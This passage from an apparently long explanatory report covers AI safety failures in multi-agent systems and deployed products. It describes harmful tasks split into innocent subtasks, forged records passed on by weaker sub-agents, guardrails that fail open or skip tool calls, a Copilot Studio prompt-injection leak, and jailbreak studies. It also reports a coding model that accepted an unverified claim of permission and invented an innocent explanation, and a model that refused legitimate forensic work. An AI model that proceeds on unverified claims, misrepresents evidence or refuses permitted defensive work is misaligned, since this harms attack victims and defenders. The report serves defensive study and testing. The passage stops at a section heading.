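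Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced a harmful outcome on 73.0% of the tasks when working alone, and on 92.7% when it carried out steps planned by GPT-5 in a system called CoAct-1. The researchers ran each task three times and counted the outcome as harmful if any run caused harm, so both single-run rates would be lower.

GPT-5 was not the main cause, because when Claude filled both roles, the results by category work out to about 91% overall. Unequal step limits also weaken the comparison. Claude alone could take 15 steps, while CoAct-1 allowed up to 25, and an agent with more steps has more time to finish something harmful.

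A smaller experiment tested the instructions directly. The researchers took 43 tasks that Claude had refused when working alone but that CoAct-1 had never refused. They then gave Claude, on its own, three versions of each task:

| What Claude received | Tasks with harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 12 of 43 |
| The orchestrator's list of subtasks | 34 of 43 |
| An instruction that Claude had reconstructed from the subtasks | 37 of 43 |

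The original instruction and the subtasks were both innocent, but the original instruction told Claude what the user wanted to achieve, which helped it recognise that something on the screen was wrong. In one case, Claude read an email in light of the user's request, identified it as a phishing attempt and refused to run the attached program. When given the subtasks instead, it downloaded and ran the program. The third row suggests that Claude could not infer the user's purpose from the subtasks.

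The two arrangements had differed most on these 43 tasks, so the effect on an average task must be smaller. The experiment is good evidence that subtasks can hide a danger, but the main comparison, despite its faults, gives a better idea of how much this matters overall.

When Claude refused, it nearly always did so at its first step. In CoAct-1, the orchestrator made almost all the refusals, before delegating anything. The researchers therefore tested whether larger subtasks would make the orchestrator more cautious. They chose 80 tasks that had caused harm in at least one earlier run and varied how many steps the sub-agent could take on each instruction.

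| Steps per instruction | Number of instructions | Orchestrator's refusals | Sub-agent's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

Ding and colleagues attribute the increase from 5 to 15 to the orchestrator having to describe the whole job when it delegates it all at once. A description such as logging in to a bank and transferring money makes the risk obvious. With larger subtasks, the orchestrator also sometimes replaced a harmful step with a safe one or stopped before an irreversible step.

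Most of the improvement came in the last row, where the orchestrator did not divide the task at all. Even then, 63 of the 80 tasks went ahead without a refusal. The sub-agent refused one or two tasks whatever the size of its instructions, so in this experiment larger subtasks led the orchestrator to refuse more often but had no measurable effect on the sub-agent's refusals.

The researchers also tried two defences on agents working alone, using 50 tasks on which the safest model, Claude 4.5 Opus, had produced harmful outcomes every time. Adding an instruction to look for harm and refuse it cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 100% to 50% for Opus, but only from 98% to 84% for Sonnet. A monitoring system called MirrorGuard cut the rate from 100% to 24% for a small open model, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

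Like the GPT-4o results, these results come from models that their makers have since replaced. Anthropic has released several newer generations of Claude. One of these might recognise a phishing email from a list of clicks alone, but testing that would require repeating the comparison.

### The price of passing on more context

In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems*, notes on a conference talk, Joel (2026) recommends that orchestrators tell sub-agents the purpose of their work, that any sub-agent's refusal stop the whole system, and that the software check for harm at each step of a plan. These recommendations follow from the failures in the SafeAgents logs, but the team has not reported testing them.

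OS-Blind gives some support to the first. Claude did much better with the user's own words than with the orchestrator's subtasks, and making those subtasks larger made no difference. If the first is right, the original request is the useful thing to pass on. Neither team tested giving a sub-agent its subtask with the original request attached.

Extra context gives every sub-agent more text to process and spreads information to agents that may not need it. An agent that only has to open a web page doesn't need information about the user's medical condition. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) treats context that reaches the wrong agent as a safety violation, even if the final answer is correct and harmless. A short statement of purpose would reveal less than the whole conversation, but an orchestrator that failed to detect the danger might also omit it from the statement.

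Stopping the whole system at any refusal would make false alarms more expensive. If each of $n$ sub-agents wrongly refuses a harmless subtask with probability $f$, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a harmless job fails is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If one sub-agent's refusal stops the whole job, and each of 20 sub-agents wrongly refuses 1% of the time, 18% of harmless jobs would stop. At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newest classifiers refused live traffic, only 1% would. The rule therefore suits sub-agents that rarely refuse by mistake. When mistaken refusals are more common, the system could pause and ask the user instead.

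Enforcing sub-agents' refusals would also bring only a modest benefit, judging by the SafeAgents logs, where overridden sub-agent refusals never reached 5% of runs. Enforcing the planner's refusals looks more worthwhile. It would have stopped 44% of OpenAI Agents' runs on ASB, and the planner's refusals are based on the whole request rather than a single step. It is also easy to implement, since the software only has to check that it has received a plan before continuing.

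Monitors that reassemble the pieces of a split task are another possible remedy, and they don't require every sub-agent to know everything.

### Reports from weaker agents

Context can also be lost when a sub-agent reads something and reports back to the orchestrator. Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, using two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In both, a strong model can delegate reading to a cheaper one.

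The researchers placed forged records among genuine files about fictional events, then asked the systems 180 factual questions. They counted the questions that a system answered correctly without the forgery and wrongly with it. The experiment tested false evidence rather than jailbreaks, and it didn't ask the systems to do anything forbidden. It is relevant to jailbreaks because a warning sign in a file could be lost in the same way.

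In Claude Code, the strong model, Claude Opus 5, gave the false answer to 1 of 180 questions when it read files containing one type of forgery itself. It gave the false answer to 75 when it had to rely on reports from the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and to none when the sub-agent was another copy of Opus 5. In Codex, with a different type of forgery, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the false answer to no questions when it read the files itself, to 44 when a weaker model read them, and to 1 when an equally strong model did.

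Delegation alone therefore caused almost no errors. The errors came mainly from giving the reading to a model that was worse at spotting forgeries, and from what its reports left out. In Claude Code, Opus 5 noted the signs of forgery every time it opened the file, while Haiku's reports mentioned them in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator accepted the false record in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the 84 where the reports didn't mention the signs. The researchers didn't control what Haiku included, so other differences between the reports may explain part of this gap.

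The paper's results don't fully support its title. The combined system accepted the forgery on 75 questions, far fewer than the 136 on which Haiku, its weakest member, accepted it when tested alone. But the strong model made only one error, so anyone who had tested only the orchestrator would have badly underestimated how often the product fails.

The researchers also chose forgeries that a careful reader would catch. Other forgeries fooled the strong models even without a sub-agent. One type deceived GPT-5.6 Sol on 172 of 180 questions, which left delegation little room to make things worse. The tests forced the orchestrator to delegate, but in normal use it can open a file itself, so everyday error rates are probably lower. The models are recent, although Anthropic has since followed Opus 5 with Opus 5.5.

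Openly injected instructions failed in every system where Wang and Mannby tried them. Older models were less resistant. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found that a single injection could spread through an orchestrator to other agents with four of the five 2025 models they tested.

Simple defences reduced false answers in a small trial in a real product. Without them, the system gave the false answer in 15 of 40 cases. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record cut this to 3, and a check by an agent that had been told only that the files might be unreliable cut it to 1. The trial was too small to show which of these two defences works better. When the orchestrator read the record itself, it made no errors, but a company that always does this loses the savings from using a cheaper model. It could have the orchestrator read the record only when a mistake would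 be serious.

### Labels that decide who gets the work

An orchestrator with several sub-agents must also decide which to trust. It often has little information about them beyond a label giving the model's name, its maker and whether it is a top or a budget version. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how such labels affect safety.

The orchestrator in their benchmark, TrustFork, could not change files itself and had to authorise one of four sub-agents to do so. The researchers secretly gave one sub-agent a risky goal, such as ignoring the dangers of a harmful add-on, and left the other three working for the user. They tested 16 systems, each pairing one of eight models with one of three agent frameworks, and obtained 27,826 usable runs.

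Labels had a large effect on whose advice the orchestrator sought. It obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 26% of tasks when the labels truthfully showed which sub-agents came from its own model family, and in 75% when the labels were reversed. The labels had a smaller effect on the action taken, which the risky response determined in 18% of tasks with true labels and 25% with reversed ones. In the paper's worked examples, the models behind the labels changed along with the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

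Orchestrators acted on the risky response in 72% of cases even after another sub-agent had contradicted it. This headline figure is the average across the 16 systems, whose rates ranged from 48% to 100%. It also appears to rest on a small part of the data, because the paper counts only 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept control after a contradiction. There was usually no contradiction, and when the orchestrator could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

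Requiring all four sub-agents to respond reduced the share of tasks in which orchestrators accepted unsafe advice from 64% to 34%, but the share in which the risk spread further through the system fell by only about five percentage points. A safer response was available in 84% of the tasks where some sub-agent recommended a dangerous action, but it decided the outcome in only 25%.

The risk spread in 13% of tasks when contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action, and in 57% when the correction came after it. Once a dangerous action was complete, the system reversed the harm in only 4% of cases. An output filter would come too late for all of these cases, and Mia and colleagues gave the same warning about checks on final answers.

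The researchers tried three defences with one of the models, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three frameworks, and Mao and colleagues judge it the most consistent of the three. Most of those measurements concern how the orchestrator reached its decision, however. The score for harm in the final state, where higher is worse, gives a less encouraging picture:

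| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hiding labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Proving that labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Checking before any action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels reduced final harm in one framework and slightly increased it in the other two. Requiring a check before each action barely changed final harm, and in OpenCode it more than doubled the time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds. The check was limited by the evidence available to it, and OpenClaw in particular often failed to return the safer responses to the orchestrator.

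Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three frameworks. The researchers attribute this to orchestrators placing more trust in proven labels. A certificate can verify which model a sub-agent is, but that model may still have read a poisoned file or received a harmful goal.

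## Documented gaps where checks are skipped, late or not enforced

Harmful text can get through an orchestration layer even when nobody has fooled a filter. Developers document cases in which a check doesn't run, runs after the user has seen the text, or flags something that the product then lets through. An ordinary request can fall into one of these gaps by accident, and several result from default settings.

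### When a filter is down or slow

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for companies that build on OpenAI's models, has a filter that checks prompts and answers. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes ahead without it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026. The response still has HTTP status 200, the usual code for success. In Microsoft's example, it also gives "length" as the reason the answer ended, which a normal, filtered answer can give too. The only sign that filtering did not finish is an error entry in the filter results.

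Microsoft tells developers to check for that entry. A product that does so before displaying an answer can withhold unfiltered text, so that the product as a whole fails closed. If it checks only the status, users will see the unfiltered text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* already included the instruction to check for the entry in October 2024.

OpenAI's Guardrails library lets developers put checks around a model. When a check fails to run, the library by default reports that it found nothing, and the request continues, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart* as of November 2025. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so a typo in a settings file could disable a check on every request while the product seemed to work normally. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a device that stops when it breaks. A stricter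 option raises an error when a check fails to run.

Gateways that connect to outside filters more often fail closed. One of them, LiteLLM, gives a company a single connection to many models. According to LiteLLM, its general-purpose connector in September 2026 blocked requests by default when a filter was unreachable or returned an error. Its connectors for three commercial filters also block requests by default when the filter is unreachable, according to LiteLLM's pages on Vigil Guard, PANW Prisma AIRS and PromptGuard. Developers can switch any of these connectors to fail open.

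Fiddler's filter for LiteLLM has opposite defaults for two kinds of failure. If Fiddler's service is unreachable, LiteLLM blocks the request. If the service responds but a detector inside it has timed out, the request goes through by default, according to Fiddler. A team that tested the filter only by disconnecting the service could wrongly conclude that every failure blocks the request.

A fail-open setting can also cover more failures than a team intended. NeuralTrust, a security company, says the setting in its LiteLLM connector applies to every unsuccessful response, including rejected credentials and exceeded usage limits. With the setting on, expired credentials could disable the filter until somebody noticed, and usage limits would disable it when traffic was heaviest.

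### Routes that bypass the filter

LiteLLM's PromptGuard connector does not run on every request by default, so a developer has to turn it on for all requests or name the filter in each one. As of December 2025, LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints, which forward requests directly to an outside service, also ran no checks unless the developer enabled them, according to LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints*.

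LiteLLM's *Guardrails* settings from November 2026 also let a developer exempt streamed requests, standing instructions or tool results from a check. There can be good reasons for this. For example, some applications send long standing instructions with every request, which a strict filter may mistake for an attack. But an engineer who later adds a tool may not know that the filter skips its results.

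Microsoft said in June 2026 that when a company assigns a set of checks to a model on Azure, a single request can override it by specifying a different set. Users of the company's finished product normally can't do this, but any programmer with the company's access key could choose a weaker set if one exists.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a more reliable arrangement for Bedrock, its model rental service. An administrator can write account-wide permissions that make a guardrail mandatory for model calls, according to AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, so a company using Bedrock no longer depends on every programmer remembering to add the filter. But the rule covers only model calls, and agents do much of their work through tools.

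### Tool calls and chains of agents

The OpenAI Agents SDK, which Arora and colleagues tested as OpenAI Agents, runs input checks only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* as of November 2026. Suppose a planner agent passes a task to a researcher agent, which passes notes to a writer agent. The input check covers the user's message to the planner and the output check covers the writer's answer, but neither covers what the researcher received or wrote. If the researcher sent an email, the output check could detect it only from the writer's answer.

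Developers can attach separate checks to individual tools. These checks run every time any agent uses those tools, but they don't cover other tools. OpenAI warns against relying on the input and output checks alone and recommends putting a check next to any tool that has effects outside the conversation.

In the same framework, an input check can either finish before the agent starts or run alongside it to save time. Running them together is fairly safe if the agent only writes text, because the software can discard the text if the check flags the input. An agent with tools might already have acted by then, so OpenAI recommends finishing the check first when starting the agent is risky.

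Bedrock's guardrails leave a wider gap. When a developer attaches one to a call through Converse, Bedrock's standard interface for conversations, it checks the text of prompts and answers but not the arguments the model writes for a tool or the results the tool returns, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* as of November 2026. In the case of the office worker who wanted a summary of a supplier's web page, the guardrail would check her request and the assistant's final answer. It would not check the supplier's page if that arrived as a tool result, or the address or body of the outgoing email.

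According to Microsoft, its Foundry platform for building AI applications can check both tool calls and tool results, but only for agents, and the feature was still in preview as of June 2026. In April 2026, Microsoft listed eight tools that supported these checks, including Bing search and browser automation. A check configured for any other tool would have no effect.

In Microsoft Foundry, an agent's guardrail replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks prompts and final answers for violence but has no rule for tools, so nothing scans the tool calls for violence, even if the model's guardrail is strict.

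Coverage can vary even when the underlying filter is the same. According to agentgateway, its gateway software can send text to a Bedrock guardrail. It includes tool results by default, but includes the arguments of tool calls only if the developer asks for them.

| Product and setting | Reads tool call arguments | Reads tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock guardrail on a Converse call | No | No |
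| Foundry guardrail on a model | No | No |
| Foundry guardrail on an agent | Optional, for some tools | Optional, for some tools |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | If the developer adds a check to the tool | If the developer adds a check to the tool |
| agentgateway with a Bedrock guardrail | Optional | By default |

AWS acknowledges the gap and publishes sample code to close it, with checks before the model reads anything, before a tool runs and after the tool returns. The sample needs some work before a company relies on it. The check before a tool runs examines only plain-text arguments, so it would skip a list of email recipients. The first check examines only the user's latest message, although AWS says it also covers data from other agents.

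### Checks that report after the text appears

Azure's filter normally checks each piece of a streamed answer before releasing it. A developer can instead choose the asynchronous filter, which shows the text immediately and checks it in the background. Any warning then arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. In October 2024 only customers Microsoft had approved could use this option, but by April 2026 any customer could switch it on.

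Bedrock offers the same choice and also holds text back by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* as of April 2026. OpenAI's Guardrails library waits for every check unless the developer turns on streaming. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that forbidden content may briefly appear when streaming is on.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has a riskier default. A developer has to enable streaming with output checks, but the standard setting then sends text to the user before checking it, in chunks of 200 tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* as of October 2026. If the model writes $v$ tokens per second, the check covers $n$ tokens at a time and the check itself takes $c$ seconds, the first token of a chunk has been on the screen for

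$$t = \frac{n}{v} + c$$

seconds when the verdict arrives. At 50 tokens a second, the first part is $200/50 = 4$ seconds. Azure's 1,000 characters are roughly 250 tokens of English, or 5 seconds at the same speed.

This assumes that the text appears as the model writes it, which is probably true. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average wait of 0.55 seconds for the first token at the same settings, and a model would have to write more than 360 tokens a second to fill a chunk in that time. However, NVIDIA's diagram shows the software collecting a full chunk before releasing it. If the diagram is right, users would see the text only for as long as the check takes.

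In four seconds, someone who reads 240 words a minute would get through 16 of the roughly 150 words in a 200-token chunk. But the check only ends the stream. The words already on the screen stay there unless the developer has written code to remove them, and a program that saves the stream keeps the whole chunk in any case. A late check therefore protects someone who comes across harmful text by accident much better than it stops someone who is trying to obtain it. It still limits the damage, because if the check flags the first chunk of a 2,000-token answer, the user gets a tenth of it.

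Smaller chunks shorten the delay, but each check covers less text. NVIDIA suggests chunks of 50 tokens for faster responses, each with 20 tokens carried over from the one before. This cuts the first part of the delay to one second, but the software runs four times as many checks, and each covers at most 70 tokens instead of 250. Harm that becomes clear only over several paragraphs would be harder to recognise. Researchers have designed filters specifically for unfinished answers, but these settings apply to whatever check the developer has installed.

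NVIDIA also offers a setting that checks each chunk before sending it, so the user never sees blocked text. Its sample configuration uses 300-token chunks, so the user would wait six seconds, plus the time the check takes, before seeing anything. With 50-token chunks, the wait would be one second plus the check, which many users would probably accept.

### Warnings that stop nothing

In January 2026, a vulnerability in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, received the identifier CVE-2026-21520. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* describes it as a flaw that let an outsider view sensitive information and classes it as a command injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same description.

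In a test by Capsule Security, instructions in an ordinary web form caused an agent to email customer data to an outside address. Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* also reports that the built-in prompt shield flagged the problem without blocking the action. Capsule, which discovered the flaw, reported it to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 15 January 2026, according to the news site Claw Times.

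This was a data leak through prompt injection, not a case of a user persuading a model to write forbidden text. It matters here because the filter reportedly recognised the attack, so a better classifier might not have prevented the leak. The evidence that the filter recognised the attack is weaker than the evidence for the flaw. The MITRE and INCIBE descriptions don't mention a warning, Claw Times cites the news outlet VentureBeat for it, and Adversa AI may be describing the same test. None of these accounts explains why the warning had no effect. The product may have been set only to record suspicious requests, or the warning may have come after the email was sent.

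In the SafeAgents experiments, the software similarly carried on after planners refused a task. In other cases, a developer deliberately chooses not to enforce a verdict. The gateway company Kong has a setting that records a violation but lets the request continue, so that a team can look for false positives before it starts blocking, according to Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* as of November 2026. This is a sensible way to introduce a filter, but the filter doesn't protect the product until someone changes the setting.

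LiteLLM has a similar log-only mode. By default, if the filter flags a prompt in this mode, LiteLLM still sends the prompt to the model but doesn't scan the answer. Developers testing a filter can see from the log how many prompts it would have blocked, but not how many of those prompts led to harmful answers. They can change this default with one setting.

### Why developers accept the gaps

Speed is the most visible reason that checks run late. In NVIDIA's measurements, users waited 0.55 seconds for the first token with streaming on and 3.68 seconds with it off. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* lists Azure's asynchronous filter among the fixes that users have reported for slow, uneven text. Switching to that filter also changes how a chatbot handles harmful answers.

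Microsoft estimates that each check in Foundry takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice in a chat. But an agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check before and after each, would take two to four seconds longer. That delay seems acceptable if the tools can send money or delete files.

False alarms are another reason. In February 2026, a user at a forensic engineering firm complained that a Foundry agent could not answer searches about forklift accidents because the violence filter reacted to factual descriptions of injuries (JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*). If most tool results are accident reports, checking them all for violence could make the agent useless. A check only for injected instructions would suit such a firm better.

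Failing closed reduces uptime. Suppose a filter works 99.9% of the time and a product receives 100,000 requests a day. On average, 100 requests a day arrive when the filter isn't working. If the product fails closed, all 100 return an error. If it fails open and one request in 1,000 is harmful, an average of one harmful request goes unfiltered every ten days, and the model may still refuse it.

That average makes failing open look safer than it is. Outages come in stretches, and 0.1% of a month is about 43 minutes, during which a persistent attacker would face only the model's own refusals. Skipped checks may not be random either, since Azure also skips a check that runs out of time, and long or unusual requests may take longer to check. On the other side, a product that depends on several filters fails closed more often. With three independent filters, each working 99.9% of the time, at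 least one is down for about

$$1 - 0.999^3 \approx 0.3\%$$

of the month, or a little over two hours.

All of these rates are hypothetical. Documentation describes what the software does when a filter fails, but it cannot show how often filters fail, how many harmful requests arrive at those moments or how many people are hurt as a result. A documented gap may never have harmed anyone, and a company that doesn't look for skipped checks in its logs would not know if it had.

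A product can use different rules for different actions. A recipe assistant could reasonably fail open when it only writes text and fail closed before it places an order. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI similarly advises developers to stop an action if its review times out. Retrying the check or sending the text to a second filter would avoid some of the errors but take longer.

### How a team can test for each gap

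A team can test for these gaps with harmless prompts. AWS's guide to Bedrock demonstrates a guardrail that blocks requests about heavy metal music. A team could set up a similar rule and place a phrase that should trigger it in the user's message, a web page, a tool call, a tool result and a message between two agents. Wherever the phrase gets through, either the check doesn't read that text or the system doesn't enforce the result.

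Some products also report how much they checked. In AWS's example, a request's record shows that the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters, because the developer had marked only part of the message for checking. LiteLLM can return a list of the checks that ran, and an empty list means none did. Streamed responses don't include this list, so they need a separate test.

The team has to break the filter in several ways to find out whether a product fails open, because Fiddler's defaults differ between an unreachable service and a failed detector. It could disconnect the filter, give it a wrong password, delay its reply and make it return an error, checking each time whether the answer still appears. On Azure, the team could also count the error entries in live traffic to measure how often its own checks fail to run, which the documentation doesn't report.

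To test for late checks, the team can record what the user's device receives before the stream stops, because the product's own log may show only that the filter blocked the answer. To test enforcement, the team can have an agent try to send a forbidden email to a test mailbox. The team should then look in the mailbox, because a warning in the log would not have revealed the leak from Copilot Studio.

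Tests of a content filter should follow the same route as real users. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reported that a filter never triggered when an agent used the model. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied that the filter worked in direct tests of the model and that the older agent software might not be applying it. The moderator saw no problem with the user's settings.

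Testing can also settle contradictions in the documentation. In June 2026, Microsoft described Foundry's "Low" setting as flagging content of low severity and above, but also called it the least restrictive. A filter that flags more is stricter, and Microsoft's 2024 guidance called the equivalent setting the strictest. A developer who chose "High" to get the strictest filter could therefore get the most lenient one. Testing the filter with a few mildly violent sentences would show which description is right.

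LiteLLM releases before 1.91.0 accept the setting that blocks a request when a filter errors, but silently ignore it, according to Fiddler. An engineer reading the settings file would therefore believe that filter errors block requests. Teams should repeat the tests whenever they change versions.

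## What is seen in deployed products and recorded misuse

Outsiders can partly measure how often finished products give harmful answers by attacking them through the same web pages that customers use.

### Seventeen products tested by hand

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 chat and text-generation products from a list of the top 50 generative AI websites. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports the results as of 10 November 2024. The testers used each product's default model and judged the answers by hand. They pursued eight goals with eight published jailbreak techniques, six using a single message and two using a conversation. For each technique, they wrote five prompts and sent each one five times to each product, making 3,400 attempts per goal and 27,200 in all.

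At least one attempt succeeded against every product. For the five goals that involved harmful content, such as malware or help with crime, single messages succeeded in 21% to 28% of attempts and conversations in 40% to 55%. Attempts to extract personal data or the model's training data almost always failed.

The gap in success rates between single messages and conversations partly reflects the choice of techniques. Unit 42 picked the two conversation techniques it had found most effective, but its six single-message techniques included some that hardly worked any more. The best single-message technique succeeded in 52% to 74% of attempts, while the two conversation techniques had average success rates of 46% and 43%.

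Unit 42 concluded that all the products were still vulnerable, though it had expected them to add strong protection on top of any the models already had. The testers could not see whether a product had a filter, so the results don't show whether filters failed or were missing. They also sent no harmless requests, so the study can't give a false positive rate.

Palo Alto Networks sells software for controlling how employees use AI products, and the article advertises it. Still, the article is fairly restrained, since it doesn't name the AI products tested and describes the tests as edge cases rather than typical use.

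In May 2026, Cisco, which also sells AI security products, reported on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Depending on the model, single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time and attacks spread over a conversation 7.9% to 88.3%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Conversations succeeded more often than single prompts against every model, so Unit 42's choice of techniques probably doesn't fully explain the advantage conversations had in its test. But Cisco tested models rather than whole products, so its figures don't show how many of these attacks a product's filters would have stopped.

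### Three cloud filters at their strictest

A second Unit 42 study, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, tested the filters separately from the model. It compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms, in tests that ended before 10 March 2025. The researchers put the same model behind each platform's filters and turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting. They note that platforms commonly call the strictest setting "Low", meaning a low tolerance for risk. This naming may explain the contradictory descriptions in Microsoft's documentation.

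The test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from a public collection. All the jailbreaks had worked in earlier tests. In a separate run with the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the jailbreaks, which left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked at input, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
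| Jailbreaks blocked at input, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmful answers caught at output, of 14 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Most of its false alarms, 95 of the 131, were mathematics questions. It was not as strict with answers, missing 6 of 14, while Platform 2 missed only one. Unit 42 concludes that output filters often failed when the model didn't refuse. That fits Platforms 1 and 3 but not Platform 2, and 14 answers are too few to rank the platforms precisely.

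The model's own refusals did most of the work. With no filters, the attack success rate would have been 14 in 123, or 11%. Output filters alone cut it to 4%, 1% and 5%. When the input filters were on, five jailbreaks still led to harmful answers on Platform 1, and none did on the other two. A developer who used Platform 1 with a more compliant model could do much worse, because its input filter let 58 of the 123 jailbreaks through. (Elsewhere the article puts that number at 51, which doesn't match its own count of blocked prompts.)

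The filters would probably stop fewer new jailbreaks, since the ones tested were public and the filters' developers could have trained on them. Few products are likely to use the strictest settings, and with more lenient ones the platforms would presumably stop fewer jailbreaks and raise fewer false alarms. Some of the answers counted as harmful, such as a short story about insider trading, are debatable.

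### Logs that attackers left behind

In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of logged prompts from people who seemed to be using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for crime. According to the analysis, the products' safeguards gave little protection. Most of the time, users simply said they were allowed to do the work, and the model went ahead.

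One user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages came close to phishing. The user replied that the addresses belonged to former members of his own social network. The model then reversed its judgement and accepted his claim, even though it could see file names that pointed to other companies' data. It made up an innocent explanation for those names.

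Other models refused or asked for proof of authorisation. One would not test a company's systems until the user supplied a written scope or a link to a bug bounty. Another refused to attack a live website without written authorisation. Some refusals came too late or had little effect. In one case, the model objected to an attack tool only after it had written a basic working version. In another, the user switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task.

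Coding tools often ask the user to approve a command before running it, which protects the user but does not protect people the user is attacking. One attacker had approved 121 types of command in advance so his tool could steal passwords with few interruptions.

Talos got the logs because the attackers had exposed them online by mistake, Talos's Nick Biasini said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Careless attackers are therefore over-represented in the logs, and more careful ones may use more elaborate jailbreaks that nobody has recovered. Successful attackers are probably over-represented too, because an attacker who was refused at once would leave a short log and no stolen data.

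Cisco Talos gives no total for the logs, requests or refusals, so nobody can turn "most of the time" into a rate. It acknowledges that some of the users may have been legitimate security testers. It recovered no conversation from the attacker who had approved commands in advance, so we don't know whether the model ever refused. Logs from a user's computer also don't record what happened at the provider, which may have later flagged and closed the account.

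Still, the logs are good evidence that an unverified claim of permission worked repeatedly, on more than one company's model. A better text classifier may not solve this, because an honest security tester would make the same claim. Stricter refusals also hurt defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response.

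Providers can instead check who is asking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic sends some riskier security work through a verification programme for defenders. Verification helps only while the verified customer is the person using the account.

### Stolen access to Azure OpenAI

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with Azure OpenAI. A key is a 52-character string that a customer's software can send with each request to prove which account it is using. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and named four defendants in February 2025.

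Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole keys from several companies and used them to generate thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the software, others adapted it and supplied access, and the rest made the images. These are one side's allegations in a civil case.

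The gateway's identity check failed first, because it received a genuine key and treated each request as the customer's own. Microsoft says in its complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the group got all of the keys, although it says in its post that same day that members collected exposed ones from public sources.

The images also had to get past Azure's content checks. The complaint describes classifiers for prompts and outputs, automatic rewriting of image prompts, and monitoring for patterns of abuse. It alleges that the group built its software to get around these protections, partly by learning from rejected prompts. McKenzie and colleagues had warned about this kind of feedback and recommended telling attackers less.

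The factual part of the complaint does not say which filter missed the images, how many prompts the filters stopped, or whether the customers whose keys were stolen had weaker filters, which Microsoft allows for approved customers. Microsoft's later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, says only that the group bypassed safety safeguards.

Stolen keys also complicate abuse monitoring, because Azure tracks each customer's use. When Microsoft confirms abuse on an account, it normally emails the customer and lets them explain. Here, that customer would have been a victim of the theft. The email could help expose a stolen key, but it isn't clear from the complaint whether that happened, or how long the group had been active before Microsoft noticed.

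Three of the alleged users got past the identity check but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, so even a perfect content filter would not have stopped them.

Later cases also appeared to involve stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals used one company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Axios reported that some of the attackers in the Talos logs also seemed to be using stolen company accounts. Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly or use a sign-in system that doesn't rely on keys.

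### An espionage campaign divided into small tasks

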